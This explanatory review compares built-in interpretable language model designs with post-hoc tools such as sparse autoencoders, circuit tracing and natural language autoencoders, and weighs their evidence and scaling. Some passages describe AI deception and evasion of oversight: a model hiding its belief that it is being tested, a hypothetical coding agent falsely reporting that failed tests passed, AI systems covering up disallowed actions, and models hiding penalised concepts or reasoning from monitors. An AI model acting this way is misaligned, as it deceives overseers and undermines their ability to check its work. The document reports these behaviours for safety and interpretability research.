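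An independent test found no benefit from intervening on the concepts. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Steerling-8B 400 descriptions of patients and messages from patients. The model detected 51 of the 144 that needed urgent attention. For the cases that doctors had written, the researchers then changed the 20 named concepts whose activations differed most between the urgent cases it had detected and those it had missed.

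Setting these 20 concepts to zero corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but lost 25 of 47 correct detections. Setting each one to the 95th percentile of its values among the hazards the model had detected corrected 19 and lost 24. Setting randomly chosen concepts to zero corrected 26 and lost 29, which was not significantly different from zeroing the 20 concepts (p = 0.84).

This is a poor result for anyone hoping to correct medical errors through concepts, but it may be weak evidence on whether the concepts match their names. Basu and colleagues describe all the concepts as medical, when only about 8% are, and they chose the 20 by their activations, not their names. The model was also bad at the task before any intervention, detecting only 36% of the hazards in these cases, and its choice of words was partly random. If every answer were drawn again at that rate, about 36% of the missed hazards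 would be corrected and 64% of the correct detections lost. With random concepts, the figures were 31% and 62%, so much of the interventions' apparent effect could be chance.

A more direct test would use ordinary text that the model writes well. Researchers could remove a named concept's contribution while holding the residual fixed, then check whether the model writes less about that concept than when they instead remove an equally large contribution in a random direction.

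## How do these designs compare with taking a standard model apart after training?

PRISM and Steerling-8B divide the final hidden state into readable parts, but they don't explain how the backbone produced that state. Post-hoc methods can examine any layer of an existing model if the researcher has access to its internal activity. Madsen and colleagues consider these methods structurally limited because nobody trained the model to make the explanation a valid way of understanding or changing it. A post-hoc explanation may still be right, but someone has to test it, usually by changing the model's activity and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

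### Reading and decomposing a finished model

The simplest tool is a probe, which typically computes a weighted sum of the activations at one layer, using learned weights, and converts it into the probability that some property is present. Probes lack what Madsen and colleagues call nativeness, because they can detect information that the model never uses.

Probes also find only what someone thought to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces its own list of features. It relies on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has numbers, by giving each feature a direction and using only a few at a time. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard loss for a list of activity values, x:

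‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

Here each z is the activation of one feature and can't be negative. The reconstruction, x̂, is the sum of the features' directions, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using a lot of activation.

Suppose x is (3, 4) and λ is 0.1. Two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild x with activations of 3 and 4, for a loss of 0.7. A single feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild it with an activation of 5, for a loss of 0.5, so minimising the loss means using the single feature. Some newer versions drop the penalty and fix the number of active features instead.

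This loss doesn't depend on what the model does with x afterwards, so the features may reconstruct the activity well without being the units the model computes with. A person or a language model names the features by looking at what activates them.

Adding the reconstruction error back as a separate term makes a sparse autoencoder's decomposition exact. If the autoencoder works on the final hidden state, every logit is then a sum of feature contributions plus a remainder, just as in PRISM. Any advantage PRISM has over a sparse autoencoder must therefore come from how PRISM's training shapes the backbone, not from the exact sum.

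Each transformer layer contains a feed-forward block, which processes every token separately. A transcoder learns to predict this block's output from its input, using only a few active features, instead of reconstructing the activity at one point. Circuit tracing replaces the feed-forward blocks with transcoders and holds the attention weights fixed for one prompt. The features' effects on one another are then additive, so researchers can draw a graph that leads from the words of the prompt through intermediate features to the answer.

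An attribution graph can suggest how a model combined two facts, which the sums in PRISM and Steerling-8B can't do. But it describes a replacement model built with transcoders, whose errors appear in the graph as unexplained terms. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph also doesn't show why the model attended to particular tokens. Researchers have to check the graph's predictions by intervening on the original model.

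Another approach decomposes the weights, which are the same for every input, instead of the activity. It looks for components that add up to the network's parameters, θ:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … .

The components should be simple, and for any one input, removing most of them should not change the output much. They are parts of the model by construction, but they have no names, and different sets of components might meet the same criteria. Researchers first tried this method on toy networks, where they could compare the result with a known mechanism.

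### Do sparse autoencoders find the model's own features?

Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, using different random starting points, and found that only about 30% of the features were shared. If the model had one true list of features, the autoencoders should have found the same ones. Instead, many different solutions seem to fit about equally well, as with Rudin's Rashomon sets. An unstable feature can still be useful, but finding it in one autoencoder is weak evidence that the model itself uses it.

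Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders could recover known features from artificial data, in which 3,200 features were packed into 100 numbers and about 20 were active at a time. When all the features were equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 67% of the variation in the data but recovered almost none of the features; one found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active for every input, recovered 99.9%.

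When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variation. But TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common. This is a problem for anyone who uses an autoencoder to look for a rare but dangerous behaviour.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with versions that were partly random. They used activity from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and ran four tests:

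- Reconstruction measures the share of the variation that the autoencoder explains.
- Readability measures how well a language model can tell which passages activate a feature from a short description of it. Guessing scores 0.5.
- Detection measures how well a single feature identifies a concept, such as positive sentiment. Guessing again scores 0.5.
- Editing measures whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French.

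| Test | Fully trained | Directions kept near random | Directions fixed at random | Activation patterns fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Readability | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Detection | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The rows come from different autoencoder designs and settings, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

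Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders, which is true mainly of the version whose directions stay near random ones. That version still has plenty of room to learn. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point, but it can also reach a similarity of about 0.6 to some other direction that it learns. Two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional activity typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

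The versions with fully fixed parts are a better control. They do about as well as trained autoencoders in detection, so a high detection score is very weak evidence that training found real features. Among tens of thousands of random features, one will often track the concept by chance. The fixed versions do clearly worse at reconstruction and editing, so training does contribute something. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a rejection of sparse autoencoders. Random concepts caused the same problem in concept bottleneck models.

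Another objection is that the reconstruction leaves out information the model uses. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that a language model whose activity at one layer was replaced with an autoencoder's reconstruction would usually predict text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. This was a rough extrapolation about the autoencoders of the time, but it suggests that a small reconstruction error can hide a large loss of capability. In its worst result, PRISM needed four to five times as much training text to match a plain model, which looks like a milder loss on a similar scale.

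Simpler methods also did well in comparisons from 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes built on sparse autoencoder features had no consistent advantage over ordinary probes, even when labels were scarce or noisy. Wu and colleagues found that prompting was better at steering models than methods that edit their internal activity, and that sparse autoencoders were not competitive. Steering Steerling-8B through its built-in concepts also worked no better than describing the concept in the prompt.

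Sparse autoencoders may also be solving a smaller problem than researchers thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that people can read most neurons directly. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI counted only about 1.7% of a model's neurons as interpretable. With better tools and a newer model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% have one main function (counting a neuron's positive and negative values separately), about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

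If this is right, ordinary models already contain readable units that are part of the computation, without anyone designing them in. But the essay is an informal working hypothesis, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* calls the research controversial. The percentages come from preliminary audits and depend on the threshold for saying a neuron has a single job. They are also based on what activates a neuron, which doesn't establish that changing the neuron has the effect its description suggests.

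### Evidence from interventions and audits

Causal tests provide the best evidence for post-hoc methods. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions. The model answered all of them correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing, when the researchers added a statement that the user meant to do harm.

The researchers found that features for detecting harm interacted with a refusal feature to steer attention away from the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature alone restored accuracy to 93%. The explanation predicted the effect of an intervention, which Prototype Transformer's built-in channels often failed to do.

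The result is preliminary and covers one behaviour in an older model. It is also stronger evidence that the feature matters than that attention plays the proposed role, because suppressing refusal could raise accuracy whatever mechanism the model uses to withhold answers.

Other tools read out concepts that a model uses on the way to an answer. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Amazon reaches the sea, a model may have to work out "Brazil" without writing it. The Jacobian lens uses derivatives, which measure how small changes in a model's activity affect later computation. It averages them over many positions in text to get one linear map for each layer, which turns that layer's activity into a list of concepts. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research from May and June 2026, Anthropic found that multi-step reasoning causally depends on a small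 set of such concepts.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an improved version, the J++ lens. Some positions contribute very noisy derivatives, so the new version groups similar activity, fits a map to each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In Anthropic's tests, it revealed intermediate steps more reliably than the original.

A list of words can't express a whole thought, but more recent tools produce sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model they want to study. One learns to turn a piece of the model's activity into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the activity from that description. Reinforcement learning trains them together to make the rebuilt activity as close as possible to the original.

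The training doesn't reward descriptions for being true, so a description could contain a false statement, or carry information in its word choice that a reader would miss, as long as the second copy can use it. This is the same problem as leakage in a concept bottleneck, with sentences in place of scores. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions nevertheless became more informative during training in all three Claude models they tested.

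Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions showed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A model that believes this may behave better than it would in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these findings with independent methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents that had to find what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool did better than agents without it, sometimes even when they had no access to the model's training data.

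An audit of this kind does not need a complete explanation. A description is useful if it gives an investigator a lead that other evidence then confirms, even if half of the other descriptions are wrong. But a radiologist deciding whether to trust one prediction may not have time to check the explanation by other means.

The leading laboratories have moved towards this more practical use. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. Neel Nanda says in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that one influence on this change was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised when it was being evaluated.

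In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar shift at Anthropic on 3 December 2026. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but this has proved difficult. It now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that reading what models write may become less effective for catching problems, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving tasks without writing out its reasoning. Tools that translate models' internal activity into text now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

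### PRISM's prototypes against a sparse autoencoder

Few experiments compare built-in and post-hoc components in the same model. Ley and colleagues did so by fitting small learned corrections, called controllers, to their largest PRISM model's answers. One controller used the active prototypes, and the other used features from a sparse autoencoder trained on the same model's final hidden states. Each had 16,384 components, with at most 32 active at a time.

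| Multiple-choice test | PRISM alone | Gain with prototypes (points) | Gain with sparse autoencoder (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 41.86% | +1.38 | +1.51 |
| OpenBookQA | 35.20% | +2.00 | −1.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | 30.38% | +1.12 | −0.94 |
| ARC-Easy | 54.88% | +6.39 | +1.70 |
| Average | 40.58% | +2.72 | +0.32 |

The prototypes did better on average, but more than half of their total gain came from ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions. The autoencoder was slightly better on HellaSwag. OpenBookQA has only 500 test questions, so a two-point gain there means ten more correct answers. Ley and colleagues left yes-or-no tests out of the average because neither controller produced consistent gains on them.

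The autoencoder may also have been undertrained. It learned from 10 million tokens, while Korznikov and colleagues trained theirs on 500 million and PRISM's prototypes developed over the model's full 10 billion. Without a third controller that uses random directions, it's hard to tell how much the gain depends on the prototypes' meaning, because a controller works much like a probe and can work with any features that contain the right information.

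### Built-in prototypes against added ones

Ley and colleagues showed in more detail how prototypes added to a finished model differ from built-in ones, using small models trained on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories. In the simplest added design, they froze the backbone and trained only the prototypes and the output matrix. In another, they also trained a small adapter that could adjust the final hidden state.

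| Model | Prediction loss (nats) | Support for the correct token from prototypes | Similarity of prototypes to their closest hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added, frozen backbone | 1.227 | 68% | 0.36 |
| Added, with adapter | 1.248 | 67% | 0.36 |
| Trained from scratch | 1.251 | 94% | 0.99 |

The models with added prototypes predicted text slightly better, but their prototypes stayed much further from real text, even though the researchers trained these models with clustering losses too.

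The versions with prototypes added after training also had a frozen or nearly frozen backbone, so the experiment can't separate the effect of adding prototypes late from the effect of freezing the backbone. If Ley and colleagues had continued to train the whole finished model with the clustering losses, its prototypes might have come closer to the built-in ones. This would matter in practice because adapting an existing model usually costs much less than training a new one.

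Even the built-in prototypes are not neatly separated. Each position in the text activates 16 of the 1,024 prototypes. If all prototypes were equally common and independent, about 22% of random pairs of positions would share at least one. In PRISM, 73% did, so some prototypes must be active in a wide range of contexts. Without the clustering losses, the figure was 93%.

Another result suggests that built-in designs and post-hoc tools can complement each other, because training for prototypes made a model easier to take apart afterwards. Ley and colleagues trained the same kind of sparse autoencoder on three TinyStories models and replaced each model's final hidden state with the autoencoder's reconstruction. This raised perplexity by about 60% in the plain model, 39% in a version of PRISM without clustering losses, and 30% in PRISM.

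All of these comparisons come from PRISM's own developers, who chose the tasks, the measures and the autoencoder's settings. The comparisons can show that prototype training changes a model measurably, because the models are otherwise so similar. They are much weaker evidence that prototypes beat the best available autoencoder, since developers have less reason to tune a competing method as carefully as their own. The same caution applies to Anthropic's tests of its own tools. A more convincing comparison would have outside researchers train a strong autoencoder on a plain model and test it against a matched PRISM model, using interventions that neither they nor PRISM's developers had chosen.

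### Methods side by side

The table includes a row for post-hoc concept bottlenecks, which fall between the two approaches.

| Method | Models it applies to | Cost in capability | Part of the computation covered | Source of labels | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Any model with accessible activity | None | One property at one layer | Labelled examples | May find information the model never uses |
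| Sparse autoencoder | Any model with accessible activity | None for reading; large if the reconstruction replaces the activity | Usually one layer | A person or language model, afterwards | Misses rare features; results vary between training runs |
| Transcoders and circuit tracing | Transformers with accessible activity | None for reading | Paths through many layers, for one prompt | A person or language model, afterwards | Leaves errors and the choice of attention unexplained |
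| Weight decomposition | Any model with accessible weights | None for reading | The whole network, in principle | A person or language model, afterwards | Little evidence from large models |
| Natural language autoencoder | Language models with accessible activity | None for reading | One piece of activity at a time | Text from a trained copy of the model | Training does not reward true descriptions |
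| Post-hoc concept bottleneck | Existing backbones | From under 1 to about 18 points of accuracy, depending on the concepts | From embedding to answer | Example images or another model | Meaningless or mislabelled concepts can still be accurate |
| ProtoPNet | Newly trained image models | From a 3.5-point loss to a 2.9-point gain on birds | From patch embeddings to answer | Pictures of training patches | Pictures may not show why patches match |
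| PRISM | Newly trained language models | 0.05 to 0.14 nats | From final hidden state to next token | Favoured tokens and similar passages | The residual completes the sum whatever the prototypes are |
| Steerling-8B | Newly trained language models | Unknown at full size, for lack of a matched plain model | From final hidden state to next token | Machine labels for the training text | Named and unnamed parts overlap |

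Yuksekgonul and colleagues' post-hoc concept bottleneck starts with a finished network, as a sparse autoencoder does, but the converted model uses its concept scores to make predictions. The same would be true of a sparse autoencoder's features if its reconstruction permanently replaced the network's internal activity, but the converted model would then have the loss of capability that Bushnaq described.

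Sun and colleagues' CB-LLM classifiers are closer to a built-in design, because the backbone is retrained with the concept layer and the concepts can shape how the backbone represents text. After any of these conversions, an organisation that keeps using the original model still needs a post-hoc method to explain it.

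## Could these designs be used in frontier systems?

Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters and the largest PRISM model has 1.6 billion, so both are small next to frontier systems, the most capable general AI models at a given time. A developer building a frontier system this way would need to know how large a penalty the interpretable layer imposes as models grow. Madsen and colleagues concluded that the concept module imposes a small, fixed penalty and that models become more interpretable with scale. Their results are encouraging but don't firmly support either conclusion.

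### Guide Labs' scaling study

The study compared four families of language model: ordinary models that write from left to right, diffusion models like Steerling-8B, and a version of each with the concept module. For each family, Madsen and colleagues chose four compute budgets and trained four to six sizes of model on each. Smaller models got more text, so that every run on a budget used about the same compute. A curve through the resulting losses has a lowest point, which estimates the best loss that the budget can buy. They then fitted a power law to the four best losses,

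L = a × C^s,

where C is the training compute and s is the scaling exponent. With an exponent of −0.060, ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.060), or 0.871, which is a fall of 12.9%.

A second formula uses all the runs and separates the number of parameters, P, from the number of training tokens, D:

L = L∞ + A/P^p + B/D^q.

The last two terms shrink towards zero as P and D grow, so L∞ is the floor that the loss would approach with unlimited compute.

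| Family | Exponent | Fall in loss with ten times the compute | Loss floor in nats (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right, plain | −0.060 | 12.9% | 1.86 (1.52–1.93) |
| Left to right, with concepts | −0.070 | 14.9% | 1.19 (0.49–1.59) |
| Diffusion, plain | −0.053 | 11.5% | 2.66 (1.95–2.84) |
| Diffusion, with concepts | −0.072 | 15.3% | 1.94 (0.14–2.47) |

The largest compute budget in the fits was only 17 times the smallest for the plain models and 31 times for the concept models, although Madsen and colleagues describe the study as covering three orders of magnitude. Including Steerling-8B, which used about 250 times as much compute as the largest budget in the fits, makes the range much wider, but that model has no plain counterpart.

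### Is the cost fixed?

In the table, the concept model and the plain model in each pair have different exponents, and their 90% intervals don't overlap. But when they announced the study, Madsen and colleagues wrote that the concept models track the plain ones with "the same slope and a small constant gap".

The technical report instead claims that the module shifts the exponents by a small, fixed amount. Such a shift would make the gap in loss between models with and without the module change as compute increases. Suppose a diffusion model with concepts starts with a loss 5% higher than a plain one. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the ratio of the two losses by 10^(−0.019), or 0.957. The concept model would therefore match the plain model's loss after about 13 times as much compute, and have a lower loss beyond that.

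The steeper slope is probably an artefact of the smallest models. Concept models of every size have the same number of concepts, so when the backbone has only about 10 million parameters, the concept module holds 89% of the total. A model that small can't make good use of the module, which raises the loss of the smallest models and makes the line steeper. Madsen and colleagues give this explanation, but it leaves the study without a reliable estimate of the slope. Among large models, the gap could stay constant, close or slowly widen.

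The loss floors have the same problem. A floor should mostly reflect how unpredictable the text is, so two models trained on the same text should have similar floors. But the fitted floors are about 0.7 nats lower with concepts than without, and the intervals are very wide.

Madsen and colleagues also used the small runs to forecast Steerling-8B's loss. The second formula predicted 2.61 nats and the simple power law predicted 2.25, while the actual loss was 2.72. The second formula's error of 0.11 nats is good for such a long extrapolation, but it is too large to measure how much the module raises the loss, because the gaps between PRISM and its plain counterparts were only 0.05 to 0.14 nats. Steerling-8B's training also differed from that of the small runs, with heavier masking and a later phase of mathematics and code, so the error may not come from scale alone.

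The forecast of 2.61 for an 8-billion-parameter model with concepts is also below the fitted floor of 2.66 for plain diffusion models. Taken literally, this means that no plain diffusion model of any size could match it, which would be odd. The interval around that floor is wide enough to avoid a contradiction, but too wide to tell which kind of model would be better at 8 billion parameters.

The evidence on the module's size is clearer. Its share of the parameters falls from 89% to 4% as the model grows from 10 million parameters to 8 billion, and Madsen and colleagues project less than 1% at the frontier. The share falls because the module grows in proportion to the length of the hidden state, while the backbone grows with the square of that length and with the number of layers.

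This projection assumes that the concept library stays the same size, but Madsen and colleagues hope to reach millions of concepts. Each named concept needs two lists of numbers, each as long as the hidden state, one to detect the concept and one to represent it. With Steerling-8B's 4,096-number hidden state, a million named concepts would need about 8 billion parameters, as many as the whole model has now. Developers would have to compress these lists, as Guide Labs already does for unnamed concepts.

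### Does interpretability improve with scale?

Madsen and colleagues fitted similar formulas to their interpretability measures, all of which improved with compute in the small runs. For the diffusion models, compute alone explained 50% to 75% of the variation between runs, while a formula with separate terms for model size and amount of text explained 88% to 94%. The table shows each formula's predictions for Steerling-8B.

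| Measure | Predicted from compute | Predicted from size and text | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.550 |
| Concept contribution | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Match between concept names and favoured tokens (1–5) | 3.870 | 3.967 | 3.770 |

The independence loss measures how much the named and unnamed parts overlap. Madsen and colleagues emphasise that it came out better than predicted, which is true of the prediction based on compute. But it was two and a half times the 0.624 predicted by the formula that fitted the small runs better.

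Training schedules affect this measure too. In the small diffusion runs, the final phase of training reduced the independence loss by a factor of 3 to 10. Madsen and colleagues had not seen the sharp rise that occurred late in Steerling-8B's pretraining in their smaller test models. More training can therefore make the explanation worse, and tests on small models may not reveal this beforehand.

Larger models separated the named and unnamed parts better, while more training text improved the match between names and tokens. As a result, no single split of a fixed compute budget between model size and training text is best for both measures.

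Madsen and colleagues conclude that a frontier-grade interpretable model is feasible, and nothing in their study suggests that it is impossible. The study would be more convincing if it included a plain model at 8 billion parameters, or small models whose concept libraries grew along with their backbones.

### Why the backbone stays opaque

Even a concept module that didn't reduce performance would leave the backbone unexplained, as PRISM's prototypes do. Attention inside the backbone lets the model use what it computed at earlier positions in the text. That information doesn't pass through the concepts or prototypes, which affect later positions only through the tokens the model writes.

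Suppose an AI coding agent sees a test fail and later reports "All tests passed". The concept module might correctly show that the concept "software testing" made the word "passed" more likely. But a plan to hide the failure could have formed much earlier and been carried forward inside the backbone. No concept for deception has to become active, because a harmless concept like "software testing" can account for the word "passed".

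This gap matters more when models don't write down their reasoning. According to Lindsey, OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's models have shown a related change. AI systems have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey notes that investigations of these incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, which a list of contributions to its final words may not include.

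### Reasoning, tools and reinforcement learning

Madsen and colleagues ended Steerling-8B's training with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, using a version of the dataset without tools. They leave reward-based training and agents to future work, so it is unknown whether named concepts would keep their meaning through the heavy reinforcement learning used for frontier systems.

Fine-tuning alone nearly doubled Steerling-8B's independence loss, which gives some reason for doubt. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from text it generates, so the labelling network would have to keep labelling new text throughout training. Otherwise, a concept's value could gradually stop matching its name. Madsen and colleagues also suggest rewarding models according to which concepts they use. A model rewarded this way might learn to keep a penalised concept inactive and carry the same information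 in unnamed concepts or the residual.

Long chains of reasoning could produce more concept contributions than a person can read. Up to 160 concepts can be active at each position, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning could produce 1.6 million contributions. A person would need another program to summarise them, and that summary would be a post-hoc explanation that needed testing like any other.

The library mostly describes what documents are about. A step in a proof or a plan may have no topic, and a system that discovers something new may rely on ideas that nobody has named. Steerling-8B could still represent such ideas through its unnamed concepts, but a reader would have to work out what those concepts mean.

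### Constraining the interior

Some researchers try to make the model's interior readable as well, and *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys several such designs. Codebook Features, for example, approximates a network's hidden states with combinations of vectors from a learned list, but researchers have tested it only on fairly small language models. A mixture-of-experts model sends each input to a few of its many sub-networks. Anyone can see which sub-networks it used, though this doesn't explain what they did.

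In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to thousands of others. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes models that OpenAI trained on Python code while forcing most of these connections to zero. After each training step, the program keeps only the largest weights in each matrix, and it gradually reduces how many it keeps during the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

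Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of components, that could perform it with every other component fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss. The circuit for closing quoted text with the right quotation mark has only 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that record to the end of the text.

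A circuit for brackets provides stronger evidence, because the researchers used their understanding of it to predict a mistake. To decide whether a list is inside another list, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all preceding tokens. A long list should dilute this average and make a nested list look like a simple one. The model did fail on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The concept contributions in Steerling-8B's output layer could not have led to such a prediction, because they don't describe how the backbone combines earlier tokens.

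Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, in both training and use, as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. They also found that larger models were both more capable and easier to interpret when the number of nonzero weights stayed the same, but they still consider sparse models "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities".

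It is also unclear how well people could understand a large sparse model. Gao and colleagues studied three circuits closely, each of which took a researcher about a day, and the circuits for harder tasks contained components with several functions. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on leogao's forum post announcing the paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), asked how the method would scale to a model's high-level goals and principles. Those presumably involve far more than a few neurons.

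A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found individual explanations for a substantial share of the surviving weights, far more than in an ordinary model. The ordinary pretrained model it used for comparison, Pythia-70m, had only 70 million parameters, so the paper doesn't settle the question of scale.

Yordanov and colleagues constrain the interior of a much smaller model, using prototypes in every layer to carry information between tokens. Their largest Prototype Transformer has 12 layers and a hidden state of 512 numbers, compared with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in Steerling-8B. Its perplexity was 14.3% higher than a standard transformer's. The gap was 15.0% in a smaller version, so it hardly changed with size, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

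The feed-forward blocks, which contain roughly four-fifths of each layer's weights, are also the same as in an ordinary transformer. A reader could therefore see which channel carried information from one token to another and still not know what the model then did with it.

### The case for adoption

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have not publicly said that they use prototypes or concept bottlenecks in their most capable models. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls sparse training "a very ambitious bet" and a complement to post-hoc analysis. To get around the inefficiency of sparse training, it suggests either extracting sparse circuits from existing models or finding more efficient ways to train interpretable ones, which might be easier to put into production.

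Anthropic and Google DeepMind, since their turn towards practical safety work, have concentrated on tools for models that already exist.

These choices fit the developers' incentives. A developer can add a monitor to a finished model, replace the monitor if it fails, and build another when a new danger appears. A concept library has to exist before training starts, and correcting a mistake in it may require more training. If building in concepts makes a model less capable, that also helps competitors. Even Rudin's proposed ban on black boxes would exempt an opaque model that performs better than any interpretable one. Developers would have a stronger reason to switch if built-in concepts caught problems that monitors miss, but nobody has shown this with matched models.

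The case for adopting these designs is much stronger in narrow, high-stakes work. A model that grades knee X-rays needs only about ten concepts, which radiologists already use and can label. It doesn't have to plan or write code, and training an opaque model for comparison takes little compute. In the studies of knees and of breast-lesion margins, the interpretable models were about as accurate as the opaque ones. A hospital would still have to test such a model on its own patients.

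An interpretable model could also check a stronger, opaque one, with a person reviewing every case where the two disagree. Suppose the strong model gets 2% of yes-or-no cases wrong and the checker gets 8% wrong. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 9.7% of cases, and the person sees 92% of the strong model's mistakes. If both models have learned the same shortcut and the checker repeats half of the strong model's mistakes, the person sees only 50% of them.

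An opaque checker with the same error rates would produce the same figures. An interpretable checker is better only if people can use its explanations to remove shared shortcuts beforehand or to decide which model is right. The checker also has to be competent, and Steerling-8B missed about two-thirds of the urgent cases in Basu and colleagues' medical test.

Gao and colleagues propose a check tied more closely to the strong model. They train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal activity before each attention and feed-forward block. In one test, they changed the sparse model's record of a quotation mark from double to single and carried the change across a bridge. The ordinary model then became much more likely to write a single quotation mark.

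For a frontier system, Gao and colleagues suggest training such a sparse model only on a narrow area, such as deception, and using it in a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe. This would take far fewer resources than explaining the whole system. But Rudin's objection to stand-in models applies here, because the sparse model may differ from the frontier system in exactly the cases that developers want to catch. Gao and colleagues have reported bridge experiments only between models with four layers.
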